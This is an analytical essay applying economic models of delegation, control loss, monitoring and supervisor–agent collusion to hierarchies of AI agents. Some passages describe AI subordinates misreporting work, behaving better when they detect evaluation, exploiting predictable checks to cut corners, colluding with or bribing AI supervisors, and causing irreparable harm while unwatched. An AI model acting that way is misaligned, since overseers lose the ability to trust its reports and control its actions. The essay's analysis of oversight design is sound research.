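# Limits on coordination and self-control in hierarchies of intelligent agents

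## The question and the basic concepts

In a hierarchy, one party at the top divides a large task among the parties below it, they divide their parts further, and those at the bottom do the work. Firms, armies, government agencies and some systems built from AI models are organized this way. Since the 1960s, economists have asked whether the people in the middle and lower layers of a firm serve its aims well enough for the firm to keep growing. The same question applies to AIs that direct other AIs, but the record of experience with them is very short.

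An AI that directs ten subordinate AIs, each of which directs ten more, heads a hierarchy of 111 agents, with 100 at the bottom. One more layer brings the bottom to 1,000 agents, and three further layers bring it to a million. The number of supervisors is no obstacle, since there is about one for every nine workers at the bottom however many layers there are. What else could stop the AI at the top from adding layers?

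Existing products often limit the size of a hierarchy through a software setting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation in mid-2026, an agent can by default start subordinate agents, but these cannot start their own. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, allows each agent five active subordinates by default, a limit its documentation describes as a guard against "runaway fan-out". Users can change both settings. These defaults are engineering precautions and provide little evidence about where a hierarchy of capable agents would break down.

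### Principals, agents and layers

The principal is the party that delegates a task, and the agent is the party that carries it out with some freedom of action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the words in much the same way, and says a principal can be an individual, a group or some other entity. An AI can therefore be a principal. The ten AIs in the middle of the example are agents of the one above and principals of the ten below.

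A layer consists of all the agents at the same distance from the top, so the example has three layers, counting the top AI as the first. The span of control is the number of subordinates that one supervisor directs, which is ten in the example. A hierarchy with a wider span needs fewer layers for the same number of workers.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a review of the economic theory, gives managers three roles: processing information, supervising, and making decisions on the owner's behalf. All three leave room for defection, which means acting for one's own goal against an agreement or instruction that serves the whole. For example, an AI manager in a middle layer might overstate how much computing time its group needs, or report that it has checked work it never looked at.

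The top AI could try to prevent this with promises and threats, but these help only if its subordinates believe them. A commitment is a promise or threat that an agent will carry out even when breaking it would benefit that agent. Suppose the top AI promises extra computing time to any subordinate that admits a mistake. Once a subordinate has admitted one, the top AI has what it wanted and would save resources by breaking its promise.

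We can also describe all 111 agents together as a single agent with its own goals, much as people speak of what a company wants. A composite agent is a whole that we can usefully describe as an agent with its own goals, and whose parts we can describe that way too.

### Defection in its simplest form

The standard model of defection is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised the experiment behind it in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners.

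Suppose two of the middle AIs each hold data the other needs. Preparing the data takes computing time that each would rather spend on its own part of the task. An AI cooperates if it hands the data over and defects if it keeps the time for itself. Each cell below lists the first AI's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second AI cooperates | Second AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| First AI cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
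| First AI defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are conventional, and some experiments with language models also use them, including those in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026). If the second AI cooperates, the first gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The first AI gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The second AI faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

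For this reasoning to apply, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. The players don't have to be selfish, because the payoffs can measure success at any goal. If one AI cares only about the speed of the finished product and the other only about its accuracy, they can still end up in the bottom right-hand cell.

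A principal above them has a remedy that two isolated prisoners lack, because it can change the payoffs. A penalty of slightly more than 2 for every defection brings the 5 below 3 and the 1 below 0, and cooperation then dominates. But the top AI has to find out who defected, and the subordinates have to believe that it will really impose the penalty. (Repeated play can also change the result, since players can then answer one defection with another.)

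The temptation to hold back from a shared effort can grow with the size of the group. Suppose ten AIs each have one unit of computing time, which they can keep or put into a common pool that triples in value and is then divided equally among all ten. Each AI ends with 3 units if all contribute and 1 if none do. But an AI gets back only 0.3 of a unit from its own contribution, so it gains 0.7 by holding back, whatever the others do. With a hundred AIs and the same tripling, it gets back only 0.03, and the gain from holding back rises to 0.97.

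The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from Brennan and Brooks that if each addition to the common product is worth less than the one before, the temptation to defect depends on how many others contribute, not on how many players there are. Even without this objection, the temptation in this example never exceeds the one unit at stake, so a fixed penalty of one unit would deter defection in a group of any size, provided the principal could see who had held back. The dilemma alone therefore does not limit the size of a hierarchy, and any limit must come from the difficulty of observing defection and enforcing penalties.

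### Different goals, and the same goal badly coordinated

Agents can fail to cooperate because they want different things, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also fail when they want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of failure "conflict" and the second "miscoordination".

Two AIs can have "the same goal" in two senses. If each wants the largest share of computing time for itself, their goals are matching, meaning that the same description fits both goals but only one AI can get what it wants. If both want the top AI's task finished, and neither cares which of them finishes it, their goals are shared, meaning that they rank every state of the world in the same order. Only shared goals remove the motive to defect. Hammond and colleagues note that two humans rarely share goals this completely, since even teammates care who scores the winning point, while developers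 can more easily give several AIs exactly the same goal.

Agents that share a goal must still settle who does what. Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters built the clash into the training, so the failure rate does not measure how often such clashes occur in practice, but the result shows that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still block the road.

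Agents that share goals can usually avoid miscoordination by talking. One can announce its plan and the others can adapt, because the first has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, except where time is short or communication takes a lot of resources. They do not expect the same of conflict, where greater ability may make outcomes worse. If intelligence mostly prevents miscoordination, a lasting limit on coordination in hierarchies of advanced AIs would have to come from differences in goals or from the resources that communication requires.

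Even if every agent obeys its principal, the agents can still work together badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates control, which is whether an agent serves its own principal, from cooperation, which is how well the agents work together. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a fast road worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. Congestion takes 3 from each car if both choose the fast road, and 2 from each if both choose the beach road. The fast road is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one had taken the beach road instead, the average would have been 4.

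The loss remains even if each car wants exactly what its passenger wants. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals' loss can still be arbitrarily large with perfect control of every agent. Their model has one principal per agent and no layers, but the point also applies to the example of the 111 AIs. If two middle AIs are in conflict, their perfectly loyal subordinates will continue that conflict on their behalf.

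### Why there are middle layers at all

So far the middle layers have looked like a source of trouble, and the revelation principle, a well-known theorem in economics, gives reason to suspect that a principal would do better without them. According to this theorem, a principal can do at least as well by dealing with every agent directly as through any hierarchy, if three conditions hold. The principal must be able to commit to any contract, however detailed; communicating and processing information must cost nothing; and the agents must not collude, that is, make side agreements hidden from the principal and against its interest.

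Any hierarchy produces some result for each combination of facts that its members privately know. In the proof, the principal promises to produce the same results from reports that the agents send it directly. An agent that lied in its report would be treated like an agent with different private information. It could have had that treatment in the old hierarchy by acting as though it had that information, but it chose not to. So it has no reason to lie now, and the principal gets the old result without the middle layers.

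Private knowledge is still harmful. If a bottom agent used to get 15 hours of computing time for a job that needed 10, the principal has to promise it the same 15 hours for admitting that 10 would do. The first condition matters because, after the admission, the principal would prefer to give only 10 hours, and an agent that foresees this will not be honest.

Under these conditions a hierarchy can at best match central control, so its middle layers cannot improve the outcome. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that a hierarchy does match central control when each agent's contribution is monitored closely enough and contracts are made in a particular order. The extra incentive problems of delegation then disappear.

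Real hierarchies exist because the conditions fail. No owner can read a report from every employee, and an AI at the top of the seven-layer pyramid would have more than a million agents reporting to it. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) explains that when communication takes time and effort, central control loses flexibility, and the principal has to weigh that loss against the control it gives up by delegating. The principal's limited capacity makes a middle layer worth having, but it also keeps the principal from watching what that layer does. Collusion and failures of commitment cause further losses.

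An AI that could easily read and answer a million reports would need fewer layers, and might direct a million agents through a very flat structure. A limit on the number of layers therefore does not by itself limit how much one AI can control.

### What a limit on size can mean

The claim that hierarchies cannot grow beyond some point can mean different things. The weakest version is that returns diminish, so each added agent contributes less than the ones before it. A stronger version is that there is a best size, beyond which growth does more harm than good. The strongest is that there is a largest feasible size, which the hierarchy cannot exceed whatever resources it uses.

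Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, which Mookherjee restates, shows how the first two are related. Suppose each supervisor directs ten subordinates, and each added layer wastes half of what the workers at the bottom could produce. Output then grows fivefold with each layer while the number of workers grows tenfold. Three layers produce 25 units and four produce 125, so the thousand agents in the fourth layer add 100 units, or 0.1 each. The hundred agents in the third layer added 0.2 each. Each added layer contributes less per agent, but total output keeps rising, so if agents were free the top AI would keep adding layers forever.

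The hierarchy has a best size only if agents cost something to run. If each costs 0.15 units, a third layer adds more than it costs but a fourth does not, so the best hierarchy has 111 agents. If each costs 0.01 units, the best hierarchy has seven layers and 1,111,111 agents, so a fifteenfold fall in cost makes it about ten thousand times larger. Such limits deserve some caution when applied to AI, because they change with the price of computing even if the agents become no more trustworthy.

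Mookherjee describes a variant of a supervision model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) in which a hierarchy has a largest feasible size. In this variant, subordinates know exactly when someone is watching them and work only during those hours. An hour of work at the bottom therefore takes an hour of a supervisor's attention, which takes an hour of attention from the layer above, and so on up to the top. However many layers it has, the hierarchy can deliver no more hours of work than the AI at the top can spend watching. This limit depends on the checks being predictable. If subordinates cannot tell when a check will come, one supervisor can keep several of them working, and in Calvo and Wellisz's model the hierarchy can then grow indefinitely.

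## How control is lost from layer to layer

A firm with more workers than its managers can supervise has to add a layer of management, and part of what the owner wants may get lost as instructions pass through it. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) modeled how these losses limit how large a firm should grow. He took the loss at each layer as given, and economists have since tried to derive it from the incentives of managers and workers. Mookherjee concluded in 2009 that they had not fully succeeded. If ordinary incentives do not produce a loss that builds up from layer to layer, the temptation to defect may not limit the size of a hierarchy.

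### A fixed loss at every layer

In the version that Mookherjee restates, every supervisor directs s subordinates and the firm has n layers, counting the owner as the first. The second layer has s members, the third has s², and the bottom layer has s^(n−1) production workers. Each layer retains a share a of what the layer above intended, so the control loss per layer is 1 − a. Without any loss a worker would produce one unit. With n − 1 steps between the owner and the worker, only a^(n−1) of that unit remains, and all the workers together produce

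(as)^(n−1).

The earlier example in which each layer wasted half of the output was the case a = 0.5.

Supervisors earn more than the people they supervise. If a production worker earns w, a supervisor one layer up earns bw, the next one up earns b²w, and so on to the top. With a price of P per unit of output, the firm's profit is

P(as)^(n−1) − w[s^(n−1) + b·s^(n−2) + … + b^(n−1)].

In a hypothetical case, the span is 5, the wage factor b is 1.5, the base wage is 1, the price is 4, and each layer retains 80 percent.

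| Layers | Production workers | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 64 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 125 | 256 | 177.1 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 625 | 1,024 | 890.7 | 133.3 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 4,096 | 4,461.0 | −365.0 |

The firm makes the most profit with five layers and 625 production workers. A sixth layer would multiply revenue by four but wages by five. Revenue per production worker falls by a fifth with each added layer, from 1.64 with five layers to 1.31 with six. Wages per production worker stay at about 1.43, because each layer of managers is much smaller than the layer below it, so a firm with six layers would not earn enough to cover its wages.

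If each layer retains 90 percent instead, the best firm has ten layers and 1,953,125 production workers. Cutting the loss per layer from 20 to 10 percent makes the firm 3,125 times larger. If each layer retains everything, revenue per worker stays at 4 and the firm can grow without limit. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, credit M. Beckmann with a similar finding from 1960, that the cost of managers rises roughly in proportion to the firm's size and so cannot limit that size without some further loss.

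The best number of layers also has an approximate formula. In a large firm the wage bill is close to w·s^n/(s − b). If we treat n as a continuous number and set the derivative of profit to zero, we get

a^(n−1) = (w/P) × s/(s − b) × log s/log(as).

This gives 4.9 layers for a = 0.8 and 10.1 for a = 0.9, close to the whole numbers above. The right-hand side changes little with a, so the best firm retains a similar share of its workers' potential output in both cases, 41 percent when a is 0.8 and 39 percent when a is 0.9. When control at each layer is better, the best firm has more layers, so it loses about as much overall.

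The result is therefore very sensitive to small losses. With a loss of 1 percent per layer, the best hierarchy in this example has 103 layers, and the number of workers at the bottom has 72 digits. Something else would stop the hierarchy from growing long before it reached that size. So Williamson's model limits a hierarchy of AIs only if the loss per layer is substantial, and even a modest improvement in control could raise the limit greatly. Supervisors' pay matters much less. An AI supervisor might cost no more to run than the AIs it directs, which would make b equal to 1. The best hierarchy would then still have five layers for a = 0.8, and eleven instead of ten for a = 0.9.

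Williamson also considered a version in which the owner chooses the span and a wider span weakens control, with a = exp(−ks²). If k is 0.002, a supervisor of ten people retains 82 percent of the intended output and a supervisor of five retains 95 percent. To direct a hundred workers, a firm with a span of ten needs two steps of delegation, which leave 67 percent of the intended output. A firm with a span of five needs three steps, which leave 86 percent, but it also needs 24 managers below the owner instead of ten. In this version larger firms have more layers and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the particular formula for a.

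### Garbled messages

Williamson expected some control to be lost even when subordinates are loyal. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument, which starts from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had people pass texts and drawings along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen people had copied it.

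Williamson thought that orders travel down a firm, and reports travel up it, in much the same way. He added that a fully occupied executive who takes on new units must know less about each of the old ones. The retained share, *a*, therefore reflects losses from honest misunderstanding as well as defection, and the formula gives the same best size whichever causes the loss.

If 90 percent of an order reaches a middle manager correctly and 95 percent of that reaches the worker, the worker receives 85.5 percent of the order. This calculation assumes that later layers do not repair earlier mistakes. Marris and Mueller disputed that assumption in 1980 with a model in which monitoring corrects errors and organizations can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model because, they argue, a copy cannot be more faithful than its original.

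Errors can build up when an order is copied from one person to the next, but a worker who can look up the owner's original order does not depend on the copies. An AI at the top of a hierarchy can send identical text to a million agents, so this source of loss should be smaller for AIs than for people. Errors can still build up if each AI agent in a chain has to interpret the work of the one before.

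Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also argue that control decays over time. They simulated one superior and one honest, obedient subordinate who exchange orders, questions and answers with some random noise. A superior with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets less useful answers, and knows even less in the next round. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds in eight of ten runs, and it collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer.

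The collapse depends on how the quality of an answer is assumed to vary with the quality of the question. In their first version, the two were proportional, and control varied but never collapsed. The collapse appeared when they raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2, which they did because Bartlett's work suggested that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. They say that the model proves nothing and only makes their conjecture plausible. Even if the model is right, it would limit how long an organization lasts, not how large it can become, because the collapse can happen with only two people.

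### Monitoring that agents cannot predict

Calvo and Wellisz's *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978) was among the first papers to derive loss of control from incentives. In its model, as Mookherjee presents it, all workers and supervisors are alike. Each chooses what fraction of the week to work and would prefer to work less. A supervisor divides its time equally among its subordinates, so the more subordinates it has, the less likely it is to discover how much any one of them worked.

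If a supervisor discovers e, the agent gets that fraction of the full wage w. If nobody finds out, the agent gets the whole wage. An agent that expects discovery with probability p therefore chooses e to maximize

p·u(we) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(e),

where u is the value of the pay to the agent and v is the burden of the work. Suppose that the value of the pay is simply its amount, the burden is e², and the full wage is 2. The agent then maximizes 2pe + 2(1 − p) − e², and its best choice is e = p. It works 80 percent of the week if it expects discovery with a probability of 80 percent, and half the week if the probability is 50 percent.

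A firm cannot grow without limit if its owner is the only supervisor. As the owner hires more workers, each is less likely to be caught shirking and so works less, while more of them collect the full wage for work they did not do. At some point, hiring another worker costs more than it brings in.

Suppose the owner can now hire supervisors, and that by working the whole week the owner can watch ten workers closely enough to have an 80 percent chance of catching each one who shirks. Each worker then works 80 percent of the week. If a full week of work brings in 4, each worker brings in 3.2 and is paid 1.68 on average, so the owner makes a profit of 15.2 from the ten.

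The owner next makes these ten workers supervisors, watching them as closely as before and paying them the same wages. Their incentives have not changed, so they still spend 80 percent of the week working, now as supervisors. Each can therefore watch eight workers as closely as the owner watched ten. The firm now has 80 production workers who bring in 256, and its 90 employees cost 151.2, which leaves a profit of 104.8. If those 80 also become supervisors, they can watch 640 production workers, and profit rises to about 822. If the owner keeps repeating this step, profit grows without bound.

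The supervisors are no more diligent than in Williamson's model, since they waste a fifth of their time, but the waste does not build up from layer to layer. A supervisor that works only 80 percent of the week watches eight subordinates instead of ten, and those eight work as hard as anyone else in the hierarchy. The firm needs extra supervisors in each layer to make up for the idle time, but the workers at the bottom still put in 80 percent however many layers are above them.

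This works only if supervision is productive enough. Mookherjee's outline of the proof requires the owner to earn more by supervising one layer of workers than by spending the whole week on production. In the example, the owner earns 15.2 by supervising and could earn 4 by producing. If average pay were 2.9 instead of 1.68, the owner would earn only 3 from supervising ten workers, and adding a second layer of employees would turn that into a loss of 5. Each worker would still bring in more than it cost, but the gain from the larger workforce would not make up for the output lost when ten employees stopped producing to watch the others.

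Calvo and Wellisz also explained why supervisors and workers of equal ability can earn different wages, a difference Williamson had assumed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write that Camacho and White (1981), in *Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, mathematically refuted Calvo and Wellisz's result about size. Mookherjee nevertheless treats the result as correct, and his argument for it holds under its stated assumptions, as the arithmetic above illustrates. One of these assumptions is that supervisors report honestly what they find. The chain of supervision would break if a supervisor took bribes from its subordinates or invented its reports.

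### Monitoring that agents can predict

Agents that know exactly when someone is watching work only during those hours, so the owner's time limits how much work each layer does. With unpredictable monitoring, one week of the owner's attention in the example gets 0.8 of a week of work from each of ten workers, or eight weeks in total. If they spend those eight weeks supervising, the next layer down does 64 weeks of work, and the layer below that does 512. With predictable monitoring, each layer would do only one week of work.

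A hierarchy can grow even if its agents sometimes know when they are not being monitored. Suppose ten agents can tell when nobody is watching them, except during a fifth of the week, when they are unsure and work to be safe. Together they work at least two weeks for each week of supervision, so the amount of work still doubles with every layer. But the hierarchy now needs far more agents for the same output, so growth is profitable only if agents cost very little, as they might for an AI principal with cheap computing power.

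Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that leading language models often recognize when they are being evaluated, and that some behave better when they do. These findings are weak evidence that an AI agent could tell which of its ordinary jobs a supervisor will examine. They show that models can notice an artificial situation, but an AI supervisor could check real work instead of inventing tests, which would leave its subordinates nothing artificial to notice.

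An AI supervisor can record everything its subordinates do and decide afterwards what to read, whereas a human foreman has to be present to see whether people are working. Because the supervisor decides only after the work is done, nothing in the situation can reveal to an agent whether its work will be checked. A subordinate could still learn the supervisor's habits. If the supervisor reads only the records of failed jobs, for example, an agent can safely cut corners on any job that will look successful. Choosing the records at random would remove such patterns.

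This model leaves out the possibility that a check after the fact will come too late. When a worker idles, the firm loses some output and can withhold the wage. An AI agent that copies secret data or damages a shared system during one unwatched hour may do harm that no later penalty can repair. Random checks can therefore keep a very large number of agents working and still be inadequate against rare, serious defection. The penalty must also matter to the agent, and a principal may have nothing to withhold that an AI values the way an employee values pay.

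### Attempts to restore the limit

One unrealistic feature of Calvo and Wellisz's model is that an employer can see directly how much time a supervisor spends supervising. Mookherjee describes two later models without this feature. In Datta's model (1996), the employer judges a supervisor by examining the output of the workers below it. The same incentive scheme can still repeat from layer to layer under plausible assumptions, so the firm still has no largest size. (Datta also sketched a case in which collusion does limit the firm.)

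In Tsumagari's model (1999), neighboring supervisors report on some of the same workers, and the employer compares their reports. A supervisor who has not done the job risks contradicting a neighbor. The firm can then grow without adding layers, by adding supervisors who are each checked against their neighbors. Here too, the size of the firm has no limit under reasonable conditions. An AI principal could copy this arrangement by giving two subordinates partly overlapping work to review, though some of it would be reviewed twice.

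Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined incentives with Williamson's multiplying losses. In Calvo and Wellisz's model revenue depends only on how many production workers there are and how hard they work. In Qian's, as Mookherjee describes it, revenue is

P × M × e_n × e_(n−1) × … × e_1,

where M is the number of production workers, e_n is their effort, and the remaining factors are the efforts of the layers above them. Suppose the workers and three layers of supervisors all work at 90 percent. A worker produces 90 percent of its potential in Calvo and Wellisz's model but only 66 percent in Qian's, because the efforts of all four layers multiply.

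The pay scheme is also harsher, because an agent caught falling short of the required effort loses its whole wage. If a supervisor of s agents catches each shirker with probability 1/s, the wage must be at least s times the burden of the work, or the agent would do better by shirking. Doubling the number of agents per supervisor therefore doubles the wage each must be paid.

If an agent can only work fully or not at all, the principal makes everyone work fully. Every factor is then 1, and the firm's size again has no limit. Qian also examined the case in which effort can take any value and becomes unbearable as it approaches 100 percent. Everyone then works somewhat less than fully. According to Mookherjee, the shortfalls compound through the layers until they wipe out the firm's revenue, which again limits its size.

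Mookherjee objects that nothing in the model explains the multiplication. If a supervisor's only job is to make its subordinates work, its effort should already show up in theirs, and it is unclear why the same effort should affect output a second time. One possible reason is that a supervisor might also write the plan its subordinates follow, and workers who put full effort into a careless plan waste some of that effort. But the model doesn't include planning, so the limit depends on the production formula, much as Williamson's depended on the parameter a.

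Researchers also disagree about whether the model has a limit. Goubko and Mishin report that in Qian's model profit keeps rising with the size of the firm, though more and more slowly, and conclude that control loss does not stop the growth. The two readings differ on what happens near the top. If every layer works at 90 percent, twenty layers together retain only 12 percent. But if the shortfall is 10 percent in the lowest layer and halves with each layer above it, the layers together retain at least 81 percent, however many there are.

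Qian found that effort and wages rise towards the top of a hierarchy, and that top managers work harder as it expands. Near-perfect effort may be very expensive, but only a few agents near the top have to supply it. Whether the firm can afford it depends on how steeply the burden of work rises as an agent nears full effort, so a limit on the hierarchy's size is plausible for some agents and not for others. A principal that wanted a very large hierarchy of AIs would have reason to spend the most per agent on monitoring the upper layers, where there are few agents and each affects the work of many.

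In their model, Goubko and Mishin found that a best size exists if a manager's cost rises more than in proportion to the size of the unit the manager controls. If the cost rises less than in proportion, growth may have no limit. They cite studies finding that doubling the size of a unit raises its manager's pay by roughly 15 to 32 percent. That would place ordinary firms well within the second case, provided pay is a good measure of what a manager costs.

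Hierarchies are also limited because agents can use their private information to obtain extra pay. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) argue that the principal can recover some of this money, but only by paying the agent less than the full value of what it adds to production, which makes the firm inefficient. They found that how inefficient the firm becomes depends on the length of the hierarchy, and that the resulting costs limit the firm's size.

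This loss comes from incentives rather than an assumed multiplication, so it is a more serious candidate for a limit on hierarchies of AIs. But Mookherjee and Reichelstein found that it can disappear when monitoring is close enough and contracts are made in the right order. Mookherjee's 2006 review adds two conditions. The agents must be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, and the principal must be able to monitor either the payments or the work assignments that pass between its subordinates. An AI at the top of a hierarchy could meet the second condition fairly easily if all instructions and transfers of computing time went through a system whose records it could read.

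### Evidence from large firms

Economics textbooks often draw the cost of producing one unit as a U-shaped curve, which falls as a firm grows and rises again once the firm becomes too large to manage well. Canbäck (1997), in *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale*, found only about 60 works that discuss the rising part in any detail, and few of them tried to measure it. The available measurements suggest that unit cost falls at first, then hardly changes over a wide range of sizes, and rises only for very large firms, if at all.

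A flat cost curve would explain why large and small firms survive in the same industry. It also fits the economist Robert Lucas's observation that firms usually meet a change in demand by growing or shrinking rather than by entering or leaving the industry. But the curve can't show whether control loss is small over a wide range of sizes or roughly offsets the advantages of scale, such as spreading fixed costs over more units, because it measures only their combined effect.

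Canbäck also argued that if size had no disadvantages, a single firm would eventually produce everything, yet at the time no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten layers. The largest, Wal-Mart, had 910,000 employees in 1998. It has since grown to about two million, so a million was not a limit. Employment in large American manufacturing firms fell from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994 while total private employment rose from 99 to 123 million, but part of this contrast reflects the shift from manufacturing to services.

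Canbäck, Samouel and Price ran a more direct test in *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*. They studied 784 publicly traded American manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million, using data centered on 1998. Following later work by Williamson, they looked for four disadvantages of size: employees who feel detached from the firm's purpose, senior managers who become insulated from everyone else, weak incentives, and messages that become distorted between layers. Because none of these is easy to observe, they inferred them from organization charts, company filings, executives' biographies and similar sources, then estimated how all four relate to performance.

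All four were associated with worse performance, and the result for weak incentives was among the statistically strongest. On average, the largest firms in the sample appeared to be just past the flat part of the cost curve, where unit cost begins to rise. The disadvantages of size held back growth more than profitability, so Canbäck and colleagues concluded that a large firm can stay profitable fairly easily but has difficulty growing. These results suggest that diseconomies of scale are real but set in gradually, and that firms can operate for a long time at sizes where the diseconomies have begun to matter.

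The data come from different firms at about the same time, so they cannot show what would happen to one firm as it grew. A firm in a mature industry, for example, may be large and grow slowly without either causing the other. The study also uses "weak incentives" in a slightly different sense from the models, referring mostly to how large firms pay people. These firms tend to reward tenure and position instead of merit, because large bonuses may threaten senior managers and can encourage the wrong behavior. Employees might put in less effort as a result, but the study did not measure how much work they withheld or whether the loss multiplied from layer to layer.

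Some of these causes are also specific to people. An AI manager need not feel threatened by a subordinate's bonus, and an AI worker need not lose interest because its part of the task is small. Firms cannot easily vary the chance of discovery in one layer while keeping everything else the same, but developers of AI systems can. They could hold the agents, tasks and messages fixed, change how often and how predictably supervisors check the work, and then add layers to see whether output per worker keeps falling.

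## Collusion between supervisors and the agents they supervise

A supervisor who discovers that a worker is overpaid for the work they do can report it or keep quiet in return for a share of the money. The models in the previous section exclude such bribes because they assume that supervisors may be idle but always report honestly. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole built a model in which supervisors can take bribes, and later theories of collusion in hierarchies often start from it. If bribery becomes easier as a hierarchy grows, bribery might limit the hierarchy's size even where idleness does not.

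### Evidence that a supervisor can hide

Tirole's model, as Mookherjee presents it, has one principal, one supervisor and one agent. The agent learns whether a job is easy or hard before deciding how much effort to make, but the principal sees only the output. An agent with an easy job can therefore work less, produce what a hard job would have produced, and claim the job was hard. To get full effort on easy jobs, the principal has to pay the agent an information rent, which is extra pay beyond what would compensate it for its effort.

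The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot invent it. If the supervisor is honest, the principal can pay it a fixed wage and no longer has to pay the agent a rent when the supervisor finds proof that the job is easy.

A supervisor on a fixed wage loses nothing by hiding proof that a job is easy, and hiding it lets the agent keep its rent, so the agent can offer the supervisor part of that rent in return for silence. Tirole assumes that the agent knows what the supervisor has found and that the two can make a binding deal the principal cannot see, which makes collusion as easy as possible. Even then, they have no reason to hide proof that a job is hard, because it excuses the agent's low output.

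In an earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), Tirole expected most bribes to take forms other than money. He cited the sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, which made it hard for the foremen's superiors to learn what went on in the shops. An AI agent might bribe an AI supervisor by doing part of the supervisor's work or by giving it a lenient review later.

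Tirole argued that long relationships make collusive deals between supervisors and agents easier to enforce, which could explain why organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. An AI principal could go further and assign each supervisor to an agent for only one job.

### Paying for evidence

Suppose that on half of all jobs the supervisor finds proof that would cost the agent a rent of 10, and that the supervisor will work for an average of 4 per job. An honest supervisor then saves the principal an average of 5 per job, for a net gain of 1.

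To prevent bribes, the principal can offer the supervisor a reward of 10 for proof. The agent would have to pay more than 10 to outbid this, but hiding the proof is worth only 10 to it. If the two offers are equal, we assume the supervisor reports honestly. Since the supervisor earns the reward on half of its jobs, the principal can cut its fixed pay by 5, from 4 to −1. The supervisor now pays the principal 1 when it finds nothing and receives 9 when it delivers proof. Its average pay is still 4, so preventing collusion costs the principal nothing.

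This works if the supervisor is risk-neutral and can bear a loss. If the principal cannot charge the supervisor, fixed pay cannot go below 0, and average pay rises to 5. The supervisor then receives everything the principal saves on the agent. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme and point out that it leaves the principal no better off.

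A risk-averse supervisor wants higher average pay if its pay is uncertain. Suppose it values pay at the square root of the amount, so a guaranteed 4 is worth 2 to it. If its pay has to be 10 higher when it delivers proof, it will accept the job only for about 0.56 without proof and 10.56 with it. The average is 5.56, which is more than the principal saves.

| Supervisor | Pay without proof | Pay with proof | Average pay | Principal's gain per job |
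|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk-neutral, can bear a loss | −1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk-neutral, cannot bear a loss | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Risk-averse | 0.56 | 10.56 | 5.56 | −0.56 |

The principal can also reduce the agent's rent, so there is less to hide. In this example the cost of the supervisor's risk rises with the square of the rent, so lowering the rent from 10 to 6 reduces that cost from 1.56 to 0.56. But a smaller rent means weaker incentives, so the agent works less. In Tirole's solution, the principal both rewards the supervisor and weakens the agent's incentives. If the supervisor won't accept any risk, the principal cannot pay the agent any rent, and productivity is low. Even then, a supervisor that costs nothing is worth having, because it will pass on proof that a job is hard.

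The principal can in effect sell the business to a risk-neutral supervisor, which pays a fixed sum, keeps the profit, and bears the cost of any waste it conceals. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort reach a similar conclusion for information that the supervisor cannot prove, and also find that risk aversion makes the solution costly.

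It is unclear which row of the table would describe an AI supervisor. During training, a developer can subtract points from the AI's score as easily as add them, so the AI resembles a supervisor that can bear a loss. Once the AI is in use, though, the principal may have nothing to take from it.

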